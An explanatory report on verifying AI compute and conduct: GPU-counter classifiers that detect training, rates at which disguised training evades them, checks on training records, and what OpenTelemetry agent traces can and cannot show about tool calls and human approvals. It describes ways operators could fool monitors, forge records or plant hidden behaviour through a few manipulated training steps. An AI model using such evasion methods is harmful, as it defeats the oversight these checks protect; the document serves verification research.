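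### Accuracy on new runs

The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 per cent of the training windows as training (its recall), and 97.4 per cent of the windows it flagged were training (its precision). It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the non-training windows (its false-alarm rate).

To get these figures, the researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. They kept all the windows from a run in the same group because the classifier could otherwise have seen half of a test window's readings during training. The training data could still include another run of the same program, which makes the test easier than real use. When they held out one whole workload at a time, using only undisguised work, average accuracy was 97.6 per cent, so familiarity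 with the program probably doesn't explain much of the result.

It is less clear which runs the headline figure covers. The paper introduces it as a baseline without disguises, but the test used 1,396 runs, and the dataset contains only 983 undisguised ones. The paper also reports 100 per cent accuracy on new, undisguised work. That result can't come from the same classifier, because the headline classifier raised false alarms, and these must have been on undisguised work, since all the disguised runs were training. Perhaps adding disguised training to the examples made the classifier more likely to mistake honest inference for training. A verifier that expected cheating would still want that version, and would have to accept its false alarms.

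The classifier worked well on GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, with each model held out in turn. Accuracy was 100 per cent for eight of the nine and at least 99.4 per cent for the B200, for which the paper's text and table give slightly different figures. Training on a single GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when the classifier was trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but it often fell below 50 per cent, worse than chance, when the classifier was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A regulator would therefore want labelled readings from many kinds of chip, which the open telemetry proposal could supply. Many of the same programs ran on several GPU models, so testing on a held-out model gives little evidence of how the classifier would perform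 on new hardware running unfamiliar software.

The researchers also checked the power counter against a consumer smart plug on a desktop computer with one RTX 5080 graphics card. In the undisguised runs, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt on the GPU counter, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer. The typical error around that line was 38 watts. Across all 49 runs, wall power rose by 1.50 watts per GPU watt, mainly because some of the disguised jobs made the computer's main processor work hard, which GPU counters don't show. This is good evidence that the counter on that card follows real changes in power, although nobody calibrated the plug. It is weaker evidence for the A100 and H100, whose sensors cover only about a quarter of the running time.

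A separate workshop study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, found a similar signal by another method. It fitted a detector only to power recordings of Llama language models being trained, then measured how far other recordings were from that pattern. Training runs with Qwen, another language model family, were close to it. Inference and the training of an image classifier were farther away, and BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary. The study tested one GPU at a time and no disguised workloads, but it reduces the chance that the main result is an accident of one dataset.

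### False alarms in a large cluster

A false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent would produce many false flags in a large data centre. If a data centre had 10,000 GPUs and none were training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 of them in each 30-second window. Even if the windows didn't overlap, there would be 2,880 of them in a day, which makes about 880,000 false flags.

If 100 of 10,000 GPUs were training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The experiment's precision of 97.4 per cent doesn't apply here because more than 60 per cent of its runs were training. The verifier could require a higher probability before raising a flag, but would then miss more of the training.

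One remedy is to wait for several flags in a row from the same GPU. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. The table shows how many of the 10,000 GPUs would give a false alarm in a given round under three assumptions. The 90 per cent figure in the middle column is illustrative.

| Flags in a row required | Independent errors | 90% chance that a false flag repeats | Same GPUs flagged every time |
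|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 306 | 306 |
| 2 | 9 | 275 | 306 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 248 | 306 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 223 | 306 |

Requiring three flags in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms only if the errors in each window were independent. A GPU that serves a chatbot does much the same work from one minute to the next, so whatever made one window look like training is probably still there in the next. Overlapping windows make this worse because half their readings are the same.

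The published rate doesn't show which column is closest to the truth. If the experiment's 537 non-training runs were all the same length, a rate of 3.06 per cent could mean that the classifier flagged about 16 of them from start to finish, or that it flagged every run now and then.

There is some reason to expect persistent false flags. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference configurations on an H100 and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each (the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory). In 101 of them, it was within the range for training. They were testing a simple rule, and the classifier uses much more information, but the result shows that some honest inference resembles training for as long as the job runs. Thousands of GPUs in a large cluster may run the same service, so one such configuration could set off thousands of flags at once.

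A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to ask the operator what the GPU was doing than as proof of a violation. These requests would be manageable if they concerned a few services, but not if they concerned 880,000 separate windows. Researchers could help settle which is more likely by measuring how long false alarms last in long recordings of honest commercial inference.

### Disguised training

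Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them, which produced 20 families of strategies. To simulate an operator using a new kind of strategy, they trained the classifier on all but one family and tested it on the one left out.

The average detection rate was 95.2 per cent across the 18 families that did not exploit knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2 per cent with the other two included. These averages weight every family equally, but an operator would pick the one that best evaded detection, and the lowest rate among the 18 was 59 per cent. The other two families were tested in the hardest setting, where the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier, and their average detection rates were 43 and 87 per cent. After training on examples of a strategy, the classifier detected it every time.

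The researchers call the hardest setting, such as when a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier, a disaster scenario. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a reply to the paper, argues that this setting should be treated as the normal case, because rival states would both insist on inspecting any detector they agreed to use. That seems right for a treaty. But a cloud company monitoring its own customers can keep its classifier private, so the higher rates are more relevant there.

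Even a detection rate of 43 per cent might be useful if the classifier flagged 43 of every 100 windows in a long training run. A GPU that wasn't training would average about three, so a day of readings would easily distinguish the two. But misses, like false alarms, can persist. If the classifier flagged some disguised runs throughout and others never, longer monitoring wouldn't catch the ones it missed.

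Strategies that spread training over several GPUs were the easiest to detect, with detection rates of 99.6 to 100 per cent. This matters because large models need many GPUs. According to the paper, the classifier learned to recognise the traffic that GPUs exchange during training over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power while chips wait for one another. The measured detection rates are still valid, but because the explanation is a guess, it is harder to predict how well the classifier would work on a cluster with different connections.

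### Energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as operators learn to defeat other features. They argue that the threefold difference in arithmetic per token means a threefold difference in energy, which an operator can spread out but can't avoid without training less.

The ratio is sound for arithmetic, but energy also depends on how the chip does the work. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared training and inference runs on A100 GPUs in *TokenJoule* and found that runs of nearly equal length differed in energy per GPU by up to a factor of 6.6. On such chips, an operation in the general-purpose arithmetic units uses roughly 18 times as much energy as one in the matrix units, and fetching data from memory adds more.

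The energy inference uses per token varies, so there is no single figure to multiply by three. Inference has two very different phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, measured both phases on an H200 with models of about 4 billion weights. Prefill used about 10 to 14 millijoules per token when the chip handled 32 long prompts at once. In decode, handling 32 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per token more than 20-fold, because the chip could load the weights once for all of them.

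So the energy per token for the same model on the same chip can vary by far more than a factor of three without any training. Training processes many tokens in parallel, as prefill does, so it may well use less energy per token than decode with a single user. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports about 1.72 joules per generated token, over 100 times the prefill figure from Ma and colleagues, though the two set-ups aren't directly comparable.

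The verifier usually doesn't know the number of tokens either. Suppose that a GPU draws 700 watts for a whole day, or about 60 million joules. At 14 millijoules per token, it could have read 4.3 billion tokens of prompts. If training really does cost three times as much, it could instead have trained on 1.4 billion tokens:

60.5 × 10^6 J ÷ 0.014 J ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 tokens

60.5 × 10^6 J ÷ 0.042 J ≈ 1.4 × 10^9 tokens

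The energy total is the same in both cases. An operator could supply the token count, but that would be one more declaration to check, and the count would need a careful definition. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) points out that average energy per output token can fall while the energy for the whole request rises, since a longer answer spreads the fixed energy of reading the prompt over more tokens. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that one energy total can fit very different amounts of computation.

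A chip's power draw gives a little evidence about its workload. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as a short burst of high power and decode as a longer stretch at lower power. In most of the decode tests by Ma and colleagues, the H200 drew 147 to 292 watts, far below its 700-watt rating. A chip that runs near its power limit for hours is therefore probably not generating short answers for a handful of users.

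A GPU drawing near full power could still be doing other kinds of inference. In these tests, large batches with long answers brought some models close to 700 watts. Some companies also run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and a GPU that only processes prompts could stay near full power all day. The software tested also left the GPU idle between steps, and more efficient software would close those gaps and raise the power further.

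In the two-forest version of the classifier, the forest that separates training from inference doesn't use absolute power. It relies on patterns over time, which physical laws don't fix as firmly as arithmetic fixes the threefold ratio. The energy argument still supports a limit on how much an operator can gain, because a GPU that spends most of its energy on other work can't train very much.

### The cost of more detailed readings

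A verifier could learn more from measurements of each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a profiler called Nsight Compute to record counts for each kernel, including the number of operations and the amount of data loaded. Both depend on the dimensions of the model's layers, so they give an indication of the model's size.

The code in WAVE's public repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks an operator's claim that a model doing inference is at least, or at most, a certain size. It doesn't look for training. The minimum would matter to a customer who suspects that a company is serving a smaller model than the one they paid for. The software searches for a model that would fit the readings but break the declared limit. In the tests, the declared limits were a quarter above or below the true size. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies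 inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, which isn't comparable with their own 98.2 per cent because the tasks differ.

At the profiler's overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, a job that normally takes an hour would take 13 to 54 hours. A verifier could still use WAVE for spot checks, and profiling one request in 10,000 would add only about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent on average. Spot checks might be enough to check which model a service uses, but they can't show that a cluster did no training, because the training could happen between them.

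Detailed measurement doesn't always slow the work this much. *Herschel* (2026) describes a profiler for commercial inference that records which kernels ran and when, and adds less than 7 per cent to the time each token takes to generate. It doesn't collect WAVE's counts for each kernel, but a timeline of kernels might reveal a backward pass or an optimiser update. Developers would probably object more to sharing this timeline than to sharing power and temperature, since the sequence of kernels reveals a lot about how a model works. Like the counters, the timeline comes from software on the operator's machines.

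### Larger clusters and other kinds of work

Each job in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment ran on a single machine with at most eight GPUs. The largest AI companies train on tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, with pauses for failures, checkpoints and evaluations. Rahman and Tajdari think training at this scale will be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much. This is plausible, given how well they detected training on eight GPUs, but testing it would require readings from a large cluster whose operator is willing to label them.

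The tests also have gaps. The inference runs did not include a service with many simultaneous users, which is the main work of commercial inference clusters, so the false-alarm rate there could be higher or lower than 3 per cent. The paper's breakdown of training runs doesn't list any reinforcement learning, in which a GPU may spend minutes at a time on work that is physically the same as inference. The disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, and an operator that wrote its own GPU kernels might hide its work better. All the chips came from NVIDIA, but Google and Amazon also run large models on their own chips.

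All the detection rates also assume that the counter readings haven't been falsified. If the operator controls the whole machine, the results depend either on hardware protections that today's chips don't fully provide or on sensors that the verifier owns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used one such sensor, a current probe clamped around a GPU's power cables.

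## Checking how a model was trained from its training records

GPU counters may show that a cluster trained a model, but they show almost nothing about the training data or procedure. To check claims about those, a verifier needs records from the training software and a way to test whether the records match what the chips computed.

### What the record has to contain

A good training record would let a stranger restart the training at many points along the way and get nearly the same result.

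| Part of the record | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Code version, including libraries and number formats | It defines the procedure to repeat |
| Hashes of the training data, in order of use | They tie the record to particular files |
| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size | The size of every weight update depends on them |
| Random seeds | They reproduce the starting weights and the shuffling of the data |
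| Checkpoints, with the optimiser's internal state | They are the points from which to restart |
| Evaluation results, with the test questions, settings and a hash of the tested weights | They tie a safety test to one particular model |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Resuming training requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights, because common optimisers store running averages of past gradients.

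Experiment trackers, the programs that developers use to compare runs, typically keep the settings and the loss curve, and often the code version. Developers usually have to record the exact order of the data and save the full checkpoints themselves. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, not counting the optimiser's state.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that builds part of this record automatically. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform runs the training and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. A verifier can confirm that nobody swapped the files afterwards, but has to trust whoever runs the platform. The current version supports models for images and tables, but not language models.

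### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check large training runs without seeing the developer's data or weights:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The operator stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, or sends a signed hash to a server that the verifier trusts.
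2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings and random seed, the data in order, and checkpoints from along the way. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
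5. The two sides load the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both of them trust and that has no connection to the outside. There the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one.
6. If the transcript passes, programs in the same cluster check it against the rules, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data, and report only the outcome.

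The copies have to be taken at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could load different weights just beforehand. They can be infrequent. Shavit calculated that with one copy per chip every ten days on average, inspecting about 770 of an owner's 100,000 chips each year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end.

The scheme needs firmware that the operator can't replace, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The firmware also can't easily distinguish a neural network from a climate simulation, so Shavit expected that some chips would have to be exempt. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's might help decide which ones.

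### How many segments to check

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier checks a random sample of segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the segments in a training record are false, checking 300 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one. 300 checks work about as well for a run of ten million segments as for one of ten thousand.

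Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, derived the same formula for runs with invented segments, and their measurements roughly matched it. The formula holds only if the developer commits to the record before anyone knows which segments the verifier will choose. Otherwise the developer could honestly run only those segments and invent the rest. In their system, the choice depends on a random number generated after the developer has published hashes of the checkpoints.

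Random checks are much less likely to catch rare cheating. By the same formula, if one segment in 100,000 is false, 300 checks will find it only 0.3 per cent of the time. This hardly matters for a limit on total computation, because so few segments can't hide much computation, but it could matter a great deal for a hidden behaviour. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) changed an image classifier's answers to ten chosen pictures by manipulating 100 of 10,000 training steps for each picture. The classifier's overall accuracy fell from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent, a drop that would probably go unnoticed.

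### Why a repeated run gives different weights

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. But (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order can depend on the chip model, the software version or which processor finishes first.

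The differences between the original run and a repeat are tiny at first, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. A repeat of a short segment from a saved checkpoint stays much closer to the original than a repeat of the whole run would. The verifier still has to compare the weights themselves, since even the smallest difference gives a completely different hash.

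The alternative is to force every calculation into a fixed order. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported that this was slow, reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point and still left a significant error. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead proposes logging how the trainer's GPU rounds its results, so that an auditor's GPU can round them the same way. This gave identical results on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU, for models with up to 117 million weights. But Su and colleagues estimate that it needs over 1,000 times as much storage as their own method, which tolerates small differences.

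Newer software has reduced the slowdown from computing in a fixed order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put it at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. But for one common way of splitting a model across chips, the existing settings for a fixed order reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent. Every library and custom kernel also has to support the fixed order, and a routine update to any of them could stop the results from matching.

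### What a tolerance lets through

If exact repetition requires too many resources, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. Su and colleagues determine this experimentally by repeating honest segments on several kinds of GPU, comparing the gradients at the end of each segment, and recording the largest difference for each weight in a sample. They use these differences to set a series of limits, including one for the typical difference and one for the largest, and then triple all the limits for safety. A single limit on the total distance between two sets of weights would be simpler, but it can miss a change to only a few weights.

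Their check caught every simulated provider that skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used less precise arithmetic or altered the data. A provider that knows the limits could try to cheat within them, so they also simulated one that added as much manipulation as each check allowed. The table gives the share of attempts that changed the answer of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights.

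| Training steps per segment | Limit on total weight distance | Limits on gradient differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

Longer segments require fewer checkpoints. In one example, lengthening segments from 1 step to 2,000 reduced storage from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. But rounding differences from honest training also build up over a longer segment, so the limit has to be looser, which leaves more room for cheating. The zeros in the last column are encouraging, but they come from the inventors' own attacks, and the study excludes attacks on the optimiser's state.

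Honest developers will sometimes fail too. Before the limits were tripled, up to 0.43 per cent of honest segments exceeded them. If such failures were independent, an honest developer facing 300 checks would have about a 73 per cent chance of failing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.00433)^300 ≈ 0.73

Tripling the limits cut the rate to 0.1 per cent or less in most cases, but it was 1.1 per cent when the researchers set the limits with one dataset and used them on another. One failed segment is therefore poor proof of cheating. The verifier could first repeat the segment on other chips, and would need an agreed procedure in case it fails again.

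A verifier could use much less computation by skipping the re-running and checking only statistics such as the loss and the size of the gradients, which NVIDIA's NeMo Lens library can already record. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The statistics revealed strong tampering with the gradients. But when a cheater skipped the training and submitted copies of genuine statistics, none of the statistical detectors could distinguish the fake runs from honest ones, and only re-running segments worked. This suggests that ordinary logs alone may not be enough to verify training.

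### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* introduced the idea of re-running segments of training between checkpoints. The method was meant for disputes over who owns a model, since a thief would have the final weights but not the earlier checkpoints. Later researchers showed that a cheat could forge records that passed the checks, using less computation than honest training needs.

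Checking compliance with rules is harder than settling ownership. Shavit points out that a developer that breaks a rule can use the true record to forge a false one, and may be willing to spend more computation on the forgery than on the original training. The verifier has an advantage because the developer must commit to a record without knowing every test the verifier will run. Verifiers could keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, although rival states may refuse to accept tests they can't examine.

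Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In their procedure, the trainer commits to the random seed in advance. The verifier then looks for temporary overfitting, a model's tendency to do unusually well on an example for a while after training on it. If the record is accurate, a checkpoint should do better on the data that the record places just before it. The procedure caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

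Declared data leaves the mark that the overfitting test relies on even if the trainer also used other data. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the test couldn't reliably detect added data. Their own system makes a signed record of every update, containing hashes of the data and of a compressed summary of the weights before and after. The summary after one update has to match the summary before the next, which makes it hard to change the weights in between. The software also repeats about 1 per cent of the updates during training.

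Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It added at most 19 per cent to the training time, or almost six extra days for a 30-day run. With the complete record, a verifier can check whether the run included a particular text. The trainer could probably still use a paraphrase of that text unnoticed, because the paraphrase would have a different hash.

The practical version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's machine, and assumes that the trainer can't copy or modify it. That assumption may be good enough for a scientific leaderboard, which the system was built for, but it is a lot to assume about a government that controls all the hardware.

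### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement might be that the declared procedure, applied to data with one hash and starting weights with another, produced final weights with a third. The verifier could check this without seeing the data or the weights, so the two sides wouldn't need a trusted cluster. The proof could also include a running count of FLOP that can't go above an agreed limit.

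*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a narrower statement, which is that weights with a given hash achieve a claimed value on a declared set of text sequences. Although the name stands for a proof of training, this is closer to proving a test result, and a similar proof could support claims about safety testing.

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation such proofs require. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that training with such proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation. For models with 13 billion weights, the existing systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe take up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass. They take about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, and a large training run has millions of steps.

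In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they think would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results throughout training. When an auditor picked a step, the trainer would repeat it on ordinary GPUs and prove only that randomly chosen numbers from it were correct. By the same sampling formula, checking 4,605 numbers leaves a chance of about 10^-20 of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the step's numbers.

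They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. This looks optimistic, because the overhead is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has demonstrated. Their own survey includes proofs for larger models, but those use simplified arithmetic, so they presumably mean proofs of the exact floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform.

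The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are common in the strongest models, so even a successful proof of concept in 2029 might not cover the training runs that matter most for a treaty.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

A trainer who writes all the records could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place, while the chips did something else. To prevent this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the auditor to install network taps, devices that copy the traffic between machines and hash it. The trainer would later have to repeat a chosen step and reproduce the traffic the taps copied. The taps would miss traffic between chips inside the same machine.

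Other proposals place the taps around a whole group of machines and record all the data going in or out. The operator stores the data, and the verifier receives only hashes of it. The verifier later picks random stretches of traffic, and the operator has to show, inside a secure facility, that re-running the declared work on the recorded inputs gives the recorded outputs. A secret training run would have to get its data in and its finished weights out, and the declared work wouldn't account for that traffic.

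This is easier for inference than for training, because questions and answers are tiny compared with the gradients that chips exchange during training. For training, the boundary would have to enclose the entire cluster, or the taps would have to handle enormous traffic. The operator would also have to make the computation almost exactly repeatable, because unexplained differences in the output could carry hidden information. Someone would also have to check for channels that bypass the cables, such as radio signals or data sent through the power lines.

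Any such facility needs computers that neither side suspects of leaking secrets or faking results. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

### Claims about other runs

Records that pass these checks can support the claim that a particular run used certain data and settings. If they cover every update, they can also support the claim that the run did not use a certain text. The run's starting weights need checking too, because a developer could train a model in secret and then declare a short run that begins from that model's weights. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the data during the run, so the developer can't commit to it in advance.

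A record of one training run can't show that the developer didn't carry out others. Similarly, a signed safety test result can show that a model passed that test, but not how many others it failed. Nguyen and colleagues' system permanently stores every run that a scientist submits for checking, including rejected ones, but the scientist can do any number of other runs without recording them.

To rule out other training runs, a verifier has to account for the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers all its work, lets others verify the register, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose that a cluster has 10,000 chips, and that verified records cover 97 per cent of a 30-day month. That leaves 216,000 chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips could use them for:

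216,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This is far below 10^25, but about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The verified hours may also contain slack. If the developer ran a declared job more slowly than necessary, another job could have run alongside it even if the declared job's record is entirely accurate.

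## What logs of deployed AI systems can show

A bank that uses AI models may tell a regulator that a particular model answered a customer, or that an employee approved every payment the model proposed. GPU counters and training records provide little evidence about such claims, so a verifier needs logs from the software that calls the model. Much of this software now runs agents, in which a model works on a task by choosing tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and uses the results to decide what to do next.

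### The conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI define a span for each request to a model. The only fields required in every such span are the type of operation, such as "chat", and the provider's name. The name of the requested model is also required if it is available. Recommended fields include the name of the model that responded, the numbers of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped.

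Another kind of span records each use of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent and for running it. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) lists later additions for planning steps and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools.

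Operators can also attach evaluation results to the logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a record with the evaluation's name, a numerical score, a label such as "pass" and a written explanation.

All these conventions were still in Development on 4 December 2026, as *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) points out. They have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. The field for the number of tokens written to a cache also seems to have been renamed, because Holloran's sample code and OpenTelemetry's older page use different names for it. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, and by 21 August, according to Wang, it had made no official release there.

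OpenTelemetry labels only three fields in the span for a model call as stable: the error type, the server's address and its port. It tells the makers of existing instrumentation to keep producing the old field names by default, so that an update doesn't break their users' dashboards. Two companies with up-to-date software can therefore send a verifier records with different field names. The verifier would have to ask each company which version of the names it uses, and probably keep a translation table.

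### One task as a trace

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a broken kettle. The trace below is invented but follows the conventions. Times are in seconds from the start of the task.

| | Span | Parent | Start | End | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | invoke_agent refund-assistant | none | 0.0 | 52.0 | Conversation identifier |
| B | chat model-x | A | 0.1 | 2.3 | Response from model-x-0901; 1,900 input tokens, 45 output; stopped to call a tool |
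| C | execute_tool find_order | A | 2.4 | 2.7 | Call identifier |
| D | chat model-x | A | 2.8 | 4.9 | Response from model-x-0901; 2,150 input tokens, 50 output; stopped to call a tool |
| E | execute_tool issue_refund | A | 46.0 | 46.8 | Call identifier |
| F | chat model-x | A | 46.9 | 51.9 | Response from model-x-0901; 2,230 input tokens, 120 output; finished normally |

The shop also runs an automatic check on the agent's final message and attaches the result to span F. The result has the evaluation name "policy compliance", a score of 1 and the label "pass".

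The trace is reasonable evidence that model-x-0901 produced the answer, if the verifier trusts the company that supplied the model. The instrumentation copies the model's name from the supplier's reply. OpenTelemetry warns that even the provider field may be wrong, because a hosting platform may pass requests on to another company's model. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no field for a hash of the weights, so a supplier that secretly switched to a smaller model and kept the old name would leave the same trace. Detecting the switch would require a separate test, such as WAVE's check of a model's size.

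The trace gives its strongest evidence about which tool the agent called. Span E records a call to issue_refund, and span D, in which the model stopped to ask for a tool, is consistent with it. But the trace omits a tool's inputs by default, so a £20 refund and a £2,000 refund would look identical. A tool's name can also reveal almost nothing about what the agent did. If an agent has a tool that runs any command it writes, the trace will contain the same tool name whether the agent listed some files or deleted them.

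The trace is much weaker evidence that the agent called no other tool. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry relies on developers to add instrumentation by hand wherever automatic instrumentation doesn't cover the code. If the shop's developers forgot one tool, its calls would be missing and the trace would still look complete. The payment company's records would be better evidence of the refund than the trace, because the shop doesn't write them.

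**Did a human approve the refund?** The trace doesn't show whether one did, and the conventions' tool span has no field for approval. An employee might have been reading the request during the 41 seconds between the end of D and the start of E, but a slow queue could equally explain the gap.

Some products record approvals in their own way. The monitoring company Fiddler lists permission decisions among the telemetry it receives from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Wang describes approval events in TrueFoundry's agent software. A verifier would still need to know what counts as a decision. An employee may have approved a particular refund, or may have changed a setting weeks earlier so that the software approves all refunds under £50. Even a record that a named person clicked "approve" is only weak evidence that the person read the request.

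The trace can show that the final message passed some check, but not that the output was safe. As Wang notes, OpenTelemetry can record an evaluator's result but doesn't evaluate anything itself. The evaluator might be a simple rule, a person or another model. The standard record has no field for the evaluator's version or passing threshold, and OpenTelemetry's documentation gives the example of a score of 1 that could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. The check also covered only the message. If the agent had refunded the wrong customer and described the refund politely, the message might well have passed.

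A verifier could run its own check if it had the text of the conversation, but the trace doesn't contain the text unless the operator chooses to record it.

### Token counts

Suppliers define token counts differently, even though the counts look like the most objective part of the trace. In an agent's task, the model receives the whole conversation again at each step, so much of the input repeats earlier input. Suppliers can cache and reuse their processing of the repeated part.

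In span F, 2,150 of the 2,230 input tokens could come from the cache. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's similarly named field counts only uncached ones. The same request would be recorded as 2,230 tokens under OpenAI's definition and 80 under Anthropic's, a factor of about 28. OpenTelemetry's convention is to include cached tokens, so instrumentation for Anthropic's models has to add the separate counts together. Copying Anthropic's number directly into the standard field will produce a valid record with the wrong value.

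The right definition also depends on the use. To estimate how much text a model handled, a verifier would count all 2,230 tokens. To estimate computation, the 80 would be closer, because the chips had already processed the rest. A verifier who used the larger number to explain a GPU's energy use could attribute far too much of that energy to inference and miss undeclared training. Token counts for the same text can also differ between models, because each model family splits text into tokens differently.

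The number of spans isn't a reliable count of requests. Holloran recommends one span for each logical call, including any automatic retries, so a single span can cover two failed requests and a third that succeeded.

### Missing content

OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation leave out prompts, answers and instructions unless the operator chooses to record them. This text often contains personal information and takes up a lot of storage. Many companies also let more people see their monitoring data than their customer database.

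OpenTelemetry describes two options for operators who want to record the content of conversations. They can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to testing before release, or store it elsewhere with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span. The separate store also seems better for verification, because an operator could give a verifier the traces and let it request the text of a few chosen conversations. But OpenTelemetry has not yet specified a common method for recording the references, which its documentation marks as a "TODO".

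Recorded content may also differ from what the model received. Instrumentation can let operators shorten messages or edit them with their own code before storage, for example to remove names. These are good privacy measures, but a verifier who repeats a safety check on the edited text is checking something slightly different from what the user saw.

### Sampling

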